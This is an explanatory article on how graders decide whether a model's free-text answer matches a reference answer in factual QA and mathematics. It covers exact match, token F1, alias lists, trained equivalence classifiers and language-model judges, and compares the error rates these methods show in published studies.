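# Checking whether two answers are equivalent: grading short factual questions and mathematics

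## What does a grader do when it compares an answer with a reference?

To test a language model's knowledge and reasoning, researchers often ask it questions, let it answer freely, and compare each answer with one stored beforehand. The stored text is the reference answer, and the model's text is the candidate answer. The grader, which compares the two, can be a person, a short program, or a second language model. The model's accuracy on the test is the share of its answers that the grader accepts. Developers also use the grader's verdicts as a reward in training, and researchers writing about that use call graders "verifiers".

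Short factual questions are well suited to grading against a reference. An open-domain question comes without a passage to read, so the system has to find the answer in a large body of text such as Wikipedia or produce it from memory. Srivastava and Memon (2024), in *Towards Robust Evaluation*, describe the short form as an unambiguous question that asks for a precise fact. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, built a popular test of this kind, NQ-Open, from real Google queries. They kept the questions that had short answers, discarded the evidence documents, and dropped every answer of more than five tokens (a token is roughly a word), because longer ones tended to look like extracts from a page rather than canonical answers. A typical question is "What does the zip in zip code stand for?", and its reference is "Zone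 Improvement Plan".

Mathematics problems suit the method when they end in a single number or expression. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai et al., 2025) gives an example in which each of seven islands independently has treasure with probability 1/5, and the task is to find the probability that exactly four have it. The reference answer is 448/15625. A model answered 0.028672, which is the same number, but a rule-based checker rejected it because it was not written as the fraction.

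### Extraction, normalisation, comparison

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes a mathematics grader as a program that extracts part of the response, normalises it and compares it with the reference. Each step involves design decisions and can go wrong on its own.

Answer extraction finds the final answer inside a longer response. In mathematics, the model conventionally puts its result inside the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`, and the grader extracts the text between the braces. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extracts only answers in such a format, which simplifies the rest of the grading, but a response with the right number and no box fails before any comparison. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of grading errors in training, reports that the choice of extraction method alone can change scores on MATH, a collection of competition problems, by up to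 10 points.

The standard way of grading short factual questions treats the whole response as the answer, with no step to extract the answer from it. This did little harm while systems returned bare phrases, but it matters once they write sentences. For example, *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) lists the candidate "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" against the reference "1995".

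Normalisation removes differences between the answer and the reference that should not affect the grade. For factual questions, most researchers follow the scoring script of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test on Wikipedia passages (Hugging Face hosts a copy). The script converts text to lower case, deletes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and collapses runs of spaces. "The Eiffel Tower." becomes "eiffel tower". These rules are crude. Deleting the hyphen turns "s-block" into "sblock", which no longer matches "s block". The script also treats decimal points and slashes as punctuation, so 1.5 becomes "15" and 1/2 becomes "12". A mathematics grader that used it would accept 12 as an answer to a problem whose solution is one half. Mathematics graders therefore have their own rules for LaTeX delimiters, spacing, units and so on.

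Xu and colleagues define the comparison as a function that takes the question, the candidate answer and the reference, and returns 1 if the candidate is equivalent to the reference given the question, and 0 otherwise. The function can be a test for identical strings, a numerical test with a tolerance, a computation in an algebra system that first parses both expressions, or a language model's judgment. The question is an optional input in their definition, and many simple graders don't use it.

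### Exact match and token F1

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, scored answers with two measures, which open-domain testing later borrowed. Exact match accepts a candidate if, after the clean-up, its text is identical to any one of the references. Token F1 awards a score between 0 and 1 for shared words. If the candidate has *c* tokens, the reference has *r*, and *s* tokens occur in both (a repeated word counts as often as both texts repeat it), then

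precision = *s*/*c*, recall = *s*/*r*, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*s* / (*c* + *r*).

When there are several references, the grader uses the candidate's highest score. The Michael Jordan sentence has seven tokens after the clean-up and shares one with the one-token reference, so its F1 is 2/8, or 0.25. Its exact-match score is 0.

*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) includes a SQuAD question about how far researchers expect sea levels to rise between 1990 and 2100. The reference is "50–140 cm" and the candidate is "0.5–1.4 m". These are the same range in different units, but the texts share no tokens, so exact match and F1 both give the candidate a score of 0.

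The other question asks what most people believe about the relationship between NP and co-NP, two classes of computational problem. The reference is "NP is not equal to co-NP" and the candidate is "P is not equal to NP", which is a claim about a different pair of classes. Each text has six tokens after the clean-up, and five of them ("is", "not", "equal", "to", "np") appear in both. Exact match again gives 0, which is correct this time. F1 is 10/12, or about 0.83.

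Token F1 is a score, so anyone who grades with it has to choose a cut-off to turn it into a verdict, and no cut-off gets both pairs right. The problem also arises without a change of unit. One question asked what types of teachers were retiring most, and the reference was "secondary school teachers". The answer "secondary school" is correct, but its F1 is 0.8, a little below that of the false statement about P and NP. Another question asked for a characteristic of the weather in Southern California, and the reference was "infrequent rain". The answer "rain" scores 0.67, although it is wrong without "infrequent".

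Even people do poorly under exact match. Rajpurkar and his co-authors had at least three human answers to each question in their evaluation sets, and they graded the second answer against the others. The humans scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most mismatches came from one person including a phrase that another left out, as in "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough", rather than from real disagreement about the answer.

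### Equivalent, correct, and correct in the first place

Graders face three separate questions: whether the candidate answer is equivalent to the reference, whether the candidate is correct, and whether the reference is correct. Not every grading error is therefore a failure to recognise equivalent answers.

Bulian and colleagues count a candidate answer as equivalent to the reference if, given the question and its context, it contains at least the same relevant information and adds nothing misleading or excessively superfluous. This definition is deliberately asymmetric. A candidate that improves on the reference by adding a relevant detail deserves full credit, but if the longer text were the reference, the shorter one might not be equivalent to it.

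An answer can be correct without being equivalent to the reference. NQ-Open contains the question "what was the city of Beijing previously known as?", with the reference "Peking". Kamalloo and colleagues point out that "Jicheng" is also correct, but it is a different name, not another spelling or wording of "Peking". A grader that only compares the two strings would correctly find that they differ in meaning, and would therefore mark a correct answer wrong. To accept "Jicheng", it would need information about Beijing that neither string contains.

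Sometimes the reference is false. The same test lists "K'iche" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico today, but the correct answer is "Mestizos". A grader that relies on this reference will mark "Mestizos" wrong and "K'iche" right, and a better equivalence test will only make both errors more certain.

The distinction also affects what human labels mean. Bulian and colleagues showed raters the question, a passage, the reference and the candidate, and asked whether the candidate could replace the reference. In the study that the Beijing example comes from, annotators saw only a question and an answer, could use a search engine, and judged whether the answer was correct. An automatic grader could agree almost perfectly with one group and noticeably less with the other.

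A false rejection is a correct answer that the grader marks wrong, and a false acceptance is an incorrect answer that it marks right. Much of the literature calls these "false negatives" and "false positives". The definitions depend on whether the answer is actually correct, so rejecting "Jicheng" is a false rejection and accepting "K'iche" is a false acceptance. Some published counts don't follow this usage. Xin, for example, rewrites reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning and counts how many of the rewrites a grader rejects. This is a clean test of equivalence, but it cannot detect a wrong reference.

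### What an error rate is a share of

Suppose a checker makes 120 false rejections. Its error rate could be low or high depending on the denominator, and papers on grading use very different denominators.

Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, report recall, the share of right answers that a grader accepts. One widely used rule-based checker had a recall of 0.47 on WebInstruct-Verified, where answers are more varied than in the usual mathematics tests, so it rejected 53% of the right answers. Xu and colleagues instead collected 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected and found that 87,000 of them (38.5%) were right. Cai and colleagues counted 52 false rejections among 500 answers of every kind (10.4%). Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which most of the answers that graders disagreed on turned out to be wrong, and take this as a sign that language-model judges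 accept too much.

The four can be compared on an invented test in which a model gives 1,000 answers, 800 of them right. The checker rejects all 200 wrong answers and 120 of the right ones. A second grader disagrees with the checker on 125 answers. It accepts 100 of the 120 right answers that the checker rejected and 25 of the 200 wrong ones.

| False rejections as a share of | Invented test | Published result with this denominator |
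|---|---|---|
| right answers | 120 of 800 = 15% | Huang and colleagues: 53% |
| rejected answers | 120 of 320 = 37.5% | Xu and colleagues: 38.5% |
| all answers | 120 of 1,000 = 12% | Cai and colleagues: 10.4% |
| answers in dispute between two graders | 100 of 125 = 80% | Gupta and Joshi: disputed answers mostly wrong, no percentage |

The same checker can have an error rate of 12%, 15%, 37.5% or 80%, depending on how the rate is calculated. Only the 15%, the share of right answers that the checker rejects, depends little on the model under test. If a weaker model gets 200 of 1,000 answers right and the checker still rejects 15% of those, it makes 30 false rejections among 830 rejected answers. The share of rejections that are mistaken then falls from 37.5% to 3.6%, although the checker has not changed. Gupta and Joshi therefore define both rates as conditional probabilities. The false-rejection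 rate is the probability of rejection given that the answer is right, and the false-acceptance rate is the probability of acceptance given that it is wrong.

In practice, papers are less careful about what their percentages are shares of. The abstract of *TinyV* describes its 38% as a share of "model-generated responses", but the researchers drew four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems, and 87,000 is less than 9% of the resulting million-plus responses. Gupta and Joshi quote percentages from Cai and colleagues next to recall figures from other work, though Cai and colleagues label theirs "marginal rates", meaning shares of all 500 answers.

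The difference is substantial. In the same count of 500 answers, a language-model judge made 81 false rejections (16.2% of all answers) and 168 false acceptances (33.6%). Since at least 168 answers were wrong, at most 332 were right, and the judge rejected at least 24% of those. Similarly, at least 81 answers were right, so at most 419 were wrong, and the judge accepted at least 40% of those.

The rate of false acceptances on factual questions also depends on which answers are counted. In one comparison by Kamalloo and colleagues, a language-model judge accepted 30 wrong answers that contained unsupported claims. They report this as an error of about 10%, over all 301 questions, but the system under test gave only 86 wrong answers, so the judge accepted 35% of them.

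A grader may also crash or run out of time before it reaches a verdict. In Xin's audit, one of the four mathematics checkers accepted 87.3% of all the equivalent rewrites, and 100% of those on which it reached a verdict.

Disputed answers call for the most caution, because studying them leaves out the errors that both graders make. They take little work to study, since a researcher inspects only the cases where two graders disagree, and they are sometimes numerous. Two configurations of a single software library disagreed on 49.9% of Xin's pairs. Those pairs were all equivalent by construction, so each disagreement was a false rejection by one of the configurations. Ordinary test answers are not known in advance to be equivalent to the reference. In the invented test, both graders rejected 20 right answers, and a study of the 125 disputes would miss all of them.

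## How much does exact match understate accuracy on short factual questions?

Exact match may understate a system's accuracy by 13 percentage points when the system answers in the style of the references, and by nearly 60 when it answers in sentences. Kamalloo and colleagues measured this in 2023 by grading the answers of twelve question-answering systems by hand. The systems are now old, but the study shows in detail the kinds of correct answers that exact match marks wrong.

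### Twelve systems graded by hand

The researchers drew 301 questions at random from the 3,610 in the NQ-Open test set. Ten of their twelve systems search Wikipedia for relevant passages and then copy or compose a short answer. The other two are InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model, answering from memory in two settings. It received only the question in the zero-shot setting, and also 64 example questions with answers from NQ-Open's training data in the few-shot setting.

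Together the systems gave 1,490 distinct answers. Two of the researchers judged each one right or wrong without knowing which system had produced it or whether it was a reference answer. They disagreed on 202 answers (13.6%), mostly where the question was ambiguous, asked for a list or depended on the date. A third annotator judged those 202, and the majority decided. The researchers then added the accepted answers to the references and recomputed each system's accuracy, which could not fall because they only added references.

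| System | Exact match | Human grading | Share of right answers that exact match accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6% | 71.4% | 18% |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9% | 75.8% | 45% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% | 78% |
| FiD-KD | 50.8% | 73.1% | 69% |
| EviGen | 51.8% | 67.1% | 77% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% | 73% |

The last column is the second divided by the third. Over all twelve systems, accuracy rose by 24 points on average.

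### Why the ranking changed

Exact match rejects a larger share of right answers from some systems than from others, which changes how the systems rank. It accepted 78% of the right answers from DPR, which copies short phrases out of Wikipedia, but 18% of those from zero-shot InstructGPT, which tends to write long statements. Few-shot InstructGPT ranked eleventh of twelve under exact match and first under human grading. EMDR², which ranked first under exact match, dropped to joint second.

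The two InstructGPT entries show how much format can affect an exact-match score. The 64 examples raised the model's exact-match score by 21.3 points but its accuracy under human grading by only 4.4 points. Most of the apparent improvement probably came from the model learning the format of NQ-Open answers.

Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number that they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Twelve systems make 66 pairs. According to the published accuracies, the exact-match and annotator rankings agree on 39 pairs and disagree on 24, and the other three are ties, so τ is (39 − 24)/66, or 0.23. Token F1 agrees a little better with the annotators' ranking, with a τ of 0.37.

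Of the 24 reversed pairs, 17 involve one of the InstructGPT entries. Among the ten systems that search Wikipedia, exact match orders 36 of 45 pairs the same way the annotators do, and τ rises to 0.64. Exact match is therefore usable for ranking systems that answer in the same style, though even among these ten, EviGen fell from third to sixth.

The sample is too small to reliably rank systems with similar scores. Few-shot InstructGPT leads EMDR² by eight questions out of 301, and a few different judgments could have reversed their order, but they could not have moved InstructGPT back near the bottom of the ranking.

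### Which right answers exact match missed

Kamalloo and colleagues sorted the 493 distinct answers that the annotators accepted and exact match did not.

| Kind of mismatch | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Words added or dropped | 11.4% | "citizens" and "ordinary citizens" |
| Reference inside an explanation | 10.1% | "1995" and a sentence that gives the year |
| Another name for the same person or thing | 9.3% | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar" |
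| Synonyms, fuller wording, punctuation | 19.5% | "a virtual reality simulator" and "a virtual reality world" |
| Question with a list of answers, or an open-ended one | 20.6% | "the United States Postal Service" as an example of a government monopoly |
| Different level of detail | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" for the 50th star on the US flag |
| Ambiguous question or false reference | 14% | "May 07, 2018" and "February 26, 2018" for the next episode of *iZombie* |

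The first four rows, which total 50.3%, make up what the researchers call semantic equivalence. They also have a category for numbers that agree exactly or approximately, such as "about 3.99 degrees" and "3.97 degrees". The other categories add up to nearly 100%, so such cases must have been rare.

So only about half of the misses are due to wording. The Postal Service is a case like "Jicheng" for Beijing. If the references name other monopolies, even a grader that recognises every paraphrase will reject it. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026), which proposes a classification of answers to open questions, calls such answers "alternative-correct". For example, a system asked for three European cities may name three that the reference doesn't. The classification ranks these answers as high as an exact match and above a partial answer, such as one that names only two cities.

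Some of the 493 also depended on the annotators' leniency. They accepted both "1524" and "the 16th century" as answers to the same question, and both "Camping World Stadium" and "Orlando, Florida" as the place where the Citrus Bowl is held. A stricter annotator might reject the vaguer answer in each pair, which would shrink the measured gap.

### References written as patterns

Since many mismatches come from small variations in form, a test's makers can write the reference as a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings. For example, `(B\.? ?R\.?|Bhimrao( Ramji)?) Ambedkar` matches "B. R. Ambedkar", "BR Ambedkar", "Bhimrao Ambedkar" and "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar".

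CuratedTREC, a collection of questions from the TREC question-answering contests of the early 2000s, has references of this kind. Kamalloo and colleagues ran seven of their systems on its 444 questions from 2002. The systems that search for passages used the contest's own collection of about a million news articles. The annotators graded 1,872 distinct answers by the same procedure, and the first two annotators disagreed on 8.0% of them.

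The patterns understated accuracy by 9.9 points on average, compared with 24 for exact match on NQ-Open. They also ranked the systems in the same order as the annotators did, except for the two InstructGPT entries. The patterns are only partly responsible for the smaller gap, because the makers of CuratedTREC had already removed ambiguous and outdated questions of the kind that caused part of the understatement on NQ-Open.

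Even a gap of this size can change which system ranks first. Under pattern grading, LCCmain2002, a heavily engineered system from the 2002 contest, scored 88.1%, higher than every modern system. Under human grading, few-shot InstructGPT beat it by 2.9 points and zero-shot InstructGPT by 1.9, while the other modern systems remained far behind it.

### Automatic graders on the same answers

Kamalloo and colleagues also tried graders that might replace the human annotators. One was BEM, a small classifier trained on human judgments of answer pairs. They also gave InstructGPT, and then GPT-4, the question, the reference and the candidate, and asked whether the candidate was correct.

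| Grader | Right answers still rejected, of the 493 | Average shortfall against human grading | Kendall's τ with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 493 | 24 points | 0.23 |
| BEM | 217 | 7.6 points | 0.70 |
| Prompted InstructGPT | 149 | 2.9 points | 0.75 |
| Prompted GPT-4 | 137 | 3.3 points | 0.79 |

All three recovered most of the answers that differed from the reference in wording, numerical form or level of detail. They did less well on questions with lists of answers, and were nearly as bad as exact match on ambiguous questions and incorrect reference answers.

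Unlike exact match, these graders also accepted wrong answers, especially from zero-shot InstructGPT, whose long answers included supporting details that were sometimes invented. When asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, it named Jack Nicholson and described the win at length, but he won in 1976. Of its 86 wrong answers, 47 contained claims that no source supported. As a grader, prompted InstructGPT accepted 30 of those 47, while BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9.

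False acceptances and false rejections partly cancel in the accuracy figure, which can make a grader look better than it is. Prompted InstructGPT accepted 232 of 301 answers from zero-shot InstructGPT, an accuracy of 77.1%, when 215 of the 301 were right. The two totals differ by only 17, but at least 30 of the accepted answers were wrong. The grader therefore accepted at most 202 right answers and rejected at least 13, which makes at least 43 mistakes. GPT-4 came within 2.6 points of the human figure for the same system but, by the same arithmetic, made at least 26 mistakes, with at least 9 false acceptances and 17 false rejections.

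Automatic grading also changed which model ranked first. Only the annotators' grades put few-shot InstructGPT first. Grades from prompted InstructGPT put zero-shot InstructGPT first, and those from BEM and GPT-4 put FiD-KD first.

GPT-4 made a few odd errors of its own. It rejected "Jermaine Jackson" as the answer to who sang "Somebody's Watching Me" with Michael Jackson, although that was one of the reference answers and exact match would have accepted it. Twice it answered "no" but then said the candidate answer was correct, so its verdict was unclear.

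### How much depends on the human standard

An earlier re-grading shows how much the gap depends on what the human graders accept. EfficientQA was a 2020 question-answering competition in which most tracks limited how much storage a system could use. Its organisers built a new test set from real Google queries, in the same way as NQ-Open, with up to five reference answers per question. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of a re-grading by three raters of the answers from the eight leading entries.

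The raters could label an answer "definitely correct" if it was right on the usual reading of the question, or "possibly correct" if it was right on some reading. An answer counted as definitely correct if at least two raters gave it that label, and as possibly correct if at least two gave it either label. Microsoft's UnitedQA scored 54.0% on exact match, 65.8% when only definitely correct answers counted, and 78.1% when possibly correct answers counted too. Exact match understated its accuracy by about 12 or 24 points, depending on the standard.

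Across the eight entries, the stricter standard added between 5.7 and 13.5 points. Min and colleagues report these gains as a percentage of the exact-match score, ranging from 18% to 32% and averaging about 23%. The NQ-Open study's figure of 24 is in percentage points, so it isn't directly comparable with that 23%. The equivalent relative rise is about 52%, largely because of InstructGPT. For the ten systems that search Wikipedia, the average gap on NQ-Open was 18 points, which is between the gains under the two EfficientQA standards for an entry like UnitedQA.

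Close rankings changed here as well. Facebook's Hybrid system trailed UnitedQA by 0.1 points on exact match but led it by 1.6 points on definitely correct answers. Among the systems limited to 500 MiB, one from University College London and Facebook led one from the Korean company Naver by 1.4 points on exact match but trailed it by 2.8 points under human grading.

Min and colleagues examined 50 questions for which exact match had rejected a definitely correct answer. In 60% the answer meant the same as the reference, as when a system answered "around 930 BCE" and the reference was "about 930 BCE". In 20% the question contained an ambiguous reference to a person or event, and in 14% the answers differed in level of detail. The sample is small and the categories overlap, but the result is consistent with the later finding that differences in wording explain only half of the misses or somewhat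 more.

People often disagree about the rest. Two raters agreed 85.7% of the time on whether an answer was definitely correct, but only 61.3% of the time on whether the question was ambiguous. One question was "who has the most superbowl rings", which could refer to a player, a team or any person, including coaches. Two of the three raters marked "Tom Brady" definitely correct, even though two coaches have more rings. Each rater chose a different label for "Pittsburgh Steelers", which is the right answer if the question means a team.

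Min and colleagues then kept only the clear questions, 51.5% of the total. On these, the gap between the two standards shrank to about three points for the best systems, and their ranking hardly changed. On definitely correct answers, only UnitedQA and Facebook's entry in the 6 GiB track swapped places, and they were less than a point apart in both rankings. Unclear questions therefore affect reported accuracy a good deal, but they did not change the winner in this competition.

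### Newer models

In *DAFE*, Badshah and Sajjad (2025) repeated the comparison on language models that answer in ordinary prose. They took 300 questions from each of several tests, including NQ-Open and TriviaQA. Three graduate students graded each response, and the majority verdict counted. The study's string match is more lenient than the usual one because it accepts any response that contains a reference answer, even if the response is a full sentence.

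| Model | NQ-Open, string match | NQ-Open, human | TriviaQA, string match | TriviaQA, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.0% | 60.3% | 77.3% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.7% | 66.3% | 74.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.3% | 65.3% | 74.3% | 93.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 23.7% | 56.7% | 64.7% | 90.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.7% | 46.0% | 62.0% | 83.7% |

Even this lenient match understated accuracy by 23 to 35 points on NQ-Open and by 17 to 26 on TriviaQA. The students were told to judge mainly by the reference, so they probably accepted fewer unlisted answers than the 2023 annotators, who judged correctness directly. The order of the top models on NQ-Open changed again, with Llama third by string match and first by human grading.

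Among 7,500 responses across five tests, the string match accepted only 11 that the students considered wrong. A grader that looks for the reference answer inside the response can still accept a wrong answer, such as "not true" when the reference is "true". *s3* (2025), a paper on training a model to search for evidence, removed yes/no and true/false questions from its training data for this reason.

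Its results also show that strict exact match can reject most correct answers when a model tends to reply in sentences, because the score then mostly measures how often the model gives a bare phrase. The paper's own grader checks whether the answer contains the reference and, if it doesn't, uses a language model to judge the answer. This method agreed with human judgment on 96.4% of a sample. It marked 69% to 71% of Claude 3 Haiku's Natural Questions answers correct across five search settings when the model used the retrieved evidence, while exact match marked only 3% to 4% correct. On TriviaQA, the figures were 82% to 84% with the paper's grader and about 25% with exact match.

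String matching has remained unreliable since these two studies, whose models date from 2024 or earlier. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) graded answers to TriviaQA and NQ-Open questions with a lenient matcher that checks a list of alternative names, strips introductory phrases, and accepts a candidate whose characters are at least 85% similar to a listed answer. A human check of 1,200 verdicts found a missed-match rate of 30.1% and a false-match rate of 1.3%. Gaps in the list of names caused 57% of the missed matches, and wordy answers caused 32%.

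String matching can still save grading work. *ECUAS$_n$* (2026), a paper on measuring how well systems express uncertainty, prepared a clean set of 455 TriviaQA questions. For 256 of them (56%), every system's answer contained a reference answer, so nobody needed to review the grading. Each of the remaining 199 had at least one answer that string matching could not settle.

### Longer lists of accepted answers

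The simplest remedy is to give each question more references. In *What's in a Name?*, Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) did this automatically using Freebase, a large database that records alternative names for people, places and things. Their program looks up the reference in Freebase and, if it finds an entry, adds all the aliases to the list of references. For "Sun Life Stadium" it adds "Joe Robbie Stadium", "Pro Player Park", "Dolphins Stadium" and others. Exact match then accepts any name on the list. One question in Natural Questions asks for the chief executive of Apple and has the single reference "Timothy Donald Cook", so exact match marked "Tim Cook" wrong until the program added it.

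The researchers used the longer lists to grade the answers of one system, which searches Wikipedia and copies out a phrase. For TriviaQA, they used aliases that the test's creators had already collected from Wikipedia.

| Test | References found in Freebase | Exact match, original references | Exact match, with aliases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 71.6% | 34.9% | 36.4% |
| TriviaQA | 88.0% | 49.9% | 54.7% |
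| SQuAD | 32.2% | 18.9% | 19.6% |

TriviaQA gained the most because 93% of its answers are named entities. In a separate comparison on TriviaQA, Wikipedia aliases raised the score by 4.8 points, compared with 2.4 for Freebase aliases, mainly because more of the answers matched Wikipedia titles.

Accepting more strings can only raise measured accuracy, so Si and colleagues checked whether the newly accepted answers were right. For each test, they took 50 answers whose grade had changed from wrong to right, and judged 48 correct for Natural Questions, 47 for SQuAD and all 50 for TriviaQA. One doubtful case was "Rufus" as the singer of "Tell Me Something Good", where the reference was "Rufus and Chaka Khan". The check shows that the lists seldom let in wrong answers, but it doesn't measure how many right answers they still leave out.

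Adding aliases seems to recover only a small share of the correct answers that exact match rejects. Aliases raised the accuracy of Si and colleagues' system on Natural Questions by 1.5 points. In the 2023 study, human grading raised the accuracy of DPR, which uses the same search method, by 12.9 points on NQ-Open, more than eight times as much. The samples and the exact systems differ, but the gain from aliases is roughly what one should expect. Different names for the same thing made up 9.3% of the correct answers that exact match rejected in the 2023 study, and 9.3% of 12.9 points is 1.2.

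A database of names doesn't help with the other kinds of mismatch. Kamalloo and colleagues point out that numerical answers and common phrases are unlikely to appear in one, so it probably doesn't list "0.5–1.4 m" as an alias of "50–140 cm", or "ordinary citizens" as an alias of "citizens". Even when the database has an entry, the program may fail to find it because the reference spells the name differently. Explanations are even harder to match, because a language model can put "1995" into any number of sentences and no list can contain them all.

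Looser matching avoids some of these errors but introduces others. A rule that accepts an answer when at least 85% of its characters match the reference will accept a misspelt name, but also "July 4, 1975" for "July 4, 1976", since eleven of the twelve characters match.

An alias can also name the right entity but be a wrong answer to the question. Si and colleagues found such cases when they used the longer lists to label training passages. One SQuAD question asks for the semi-official nickname of Everton football club, and the reference is "the people's club". The database lists "Everton F.C." as another name for the club, so a grader with this list would accept the club's own name as its nickname. In 50 of the SQuAD passages that gained a label this way, 16 of the new answers were wrong. Only one was wrong for Natural Questions, whose questions seldom ask about a name itself.

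## Can a trained classifier recognise equivalent answers?

A list of aliases covers only the answers someone thought to write down. An equivalence classifier is a small model trained on pairs of answers that people have labelled as equivalent or not, so it can judge pairs that appear on no list. The best-known one, BEM, agrees with human raters on about 90% of the pairs that exact match rejects when the questions and answers resemble its training data. On a test with a different style of answer, it agreed with people 58% of the time.

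### What the raters had to decide

To build BEM, Bulian and colleagues first needed labels that followed a single rule, so they turned their asymmetric definition of equivalence into a short series of yes/no questions for raters. The raters could see the Wikipedia passage as they answered.

Raters first decided whether the candidate was a completely different answer from the reference. If it wasn't, they decided whether it would tell the person asking at least as much as the reference, without omitting anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous. Raters who answered "no" then judged whether the candidate removed important information and whether it added unwanted information. An earlier, much shorter wording asked only whether the second answer could replace the first, and it had often confused raters.

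To collect realistic answers, the researchers divided SQuAD's training questions into five parts. They trained a question-answering model on four parts, had it answer the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been left out once. The answers that didn't match the reference gave 9,090 training pairs. Another 8,565 pairs for evaluation came from three other systems, BiDAF, XLNet and Luke. The full set of 17,655 pairs has 23,260 ratings.

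Exact match rejects all of these pairs, but the raters called 55% of them equivalent. The share was 56% for XLNet, 54% for Luke and 32% for BiDAF, by far the least accurate of the three systems. A weaker system makes more real mistakes, so a larger share of its mismatches should be rejected.

About 2,500 pairs received more than one rating, and the raters were unanimous on over 88% of them. Two randomly chosen ratings of the same pair agreed 92% of the time. Krippendorff's α was 0.84, where 1 means raters always agree and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance.

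### Where the definition runs into trouble

The annotators in the 2023 study of NQ-Open accepted both "1524" and "the 16th century" as answers to one question. Under the asymmetric definition, "the 16th century" fails if the reference is "1524", because it leaves out relevant information, but "1524" passes if the reference is "the 16th century", because it adds a relevant detail. The rule is clear, but it makes a system's score depend on how precise the reference writer was.

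A more precise answer causes a different problem, because the extra detail may be false. SQuAD's raters could check it against the passage. When a question asked what acquired condition causes immunodeficiency and the reference was "HIV/AIDS", they accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" as an improvement. Without a passage, a grader can't check the detail just by comparing the two answers. If the reference for someone's date of birth is "1958" and the candidate is "March 22, 1958", only a grader who knows the birthday can tell whether the month and day are right. Bulian and colleagues found in a small experiment that BEM generally accepts such answers.

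An ambiguous question can have several right answers that aren't equivalent. *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* (Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus, 2022) gives the example of asking who won the last FIFA World Cup, which could mean the men's or the women's tournament. As with "Peking" and "Jicheng", a grader that tests only for equivalence will reject whichever answer isn't stored. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus dealt with this by removing vague questions from their data.

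The World Cup question also has a new answer every few years. Even whether two answers are equivalent can change with time. "February 2022" and "4 months ago" both answer "When were the last Olympics?", but they meant the same thing only in June 2022. Bulian and colleagues suggest storing the date and place of annotation with each question, which would let a grader work out whether such answers match.

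### Answers at several levels of detail

One way to avoid the "1524" problem is to store both answers and rank them. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) proposed sorting reference answers into levels, from most to least informative. For the headquarters of the Guildhall School of Music and Drama, the first level could contain "Barbican Centre" and "The Barbican", the second "London" and the third "UK".

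The grader looks for the most detailed level *i* at which the candidate matches a reference, meaning that their token F1 exceeds a cut-off. A match at any level counts as accurate. A separate informativeness score is

exp(−λ(*i* − 1)),

or 0 if nothing matches. The first level always earns 1, and λ sets how quickly the credit falls. With λ at 0.5, for example, "London" would earn 0.61 and "UK" 0.37.

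The researchers applied this to 12,452 questions from EntityQuestions, a test whose answers are people, places and other entities. They looked up a short description of each entity in the Wikidata database and had PaLM 2-L, a Google language model, write the coarser answers. The questions average 2.9 answers each. When the researchers checked 124 questions by hand, all the generated answers were true, but 6% of the questions had a trivial one, such as "a music label" for a question about which label represents a singer. In 9% of the questions, the answers were in the wrong order of detail.

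Accepting coarser answers raised the measured accuracy of PaLM 2-L by only 5.6 points, from 49.5% to 55.1%. Models tend to give a specific answer even when they can't reliably produce the right one. In three attempts at the economist Mark Bils's date of birth, ChatGPT gave three different dates, all in the correct year, 1958. Yona and colleagues therefore sampled several responses and had a model state what they had in common, which here would be "1958". With that change, the gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy at any level of detail grew to nearly 20 points.

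A grader that accepts only the most specific answer misses a good deal of partial knowledge, but mostly in systems that express uncertainty about the details. Less specific answers are also easier to guess. A model could answer "Russia" for the birthplace of anyone with a Russian-sounding name and often be right.

A general measure of similarity doesn't reliably distinguish correct but coarser answers from wrong ones. BLEURT, a model trained to score how close a generated text is to a reference, gave PaLM's exact answers an average of 0.83, its correct but coarser answers 0.28, and its wrong answers 0.26.

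### How quiz competitions decide

Trivia organisers have had to rule on such cases for decades. Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *PEDANTS*, drew on the rules of National Academic Quiz Tournaments, an American organiser of school and open contests, and of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, as well as on the EfficientQA competition. They examined 200 pairs on which BEM and human raters disagreed and looked for the rules that explained the disagreement. After dropping rules that only make sense for spoken answers, such as one on whether "cone" is an acceptable pronunciation of "koan", they were left with seven.

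| Rule | Question | Reference | Candidate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known aliases count | Who plays Red on *Orange Is the New Black*? | Kate Mulgrew | Katherine Maria Mulgrew | right |
| Numbers and dates must be exact unless the question asks for an approximation | How tall can a giraffe grow? | 16–20 feet | 18 feet | wrong |
| Less detail is fine if the essentials are there | Who discovered penicillin? | Scottish physician Alexander Fleming | Alexander Fleming | right |
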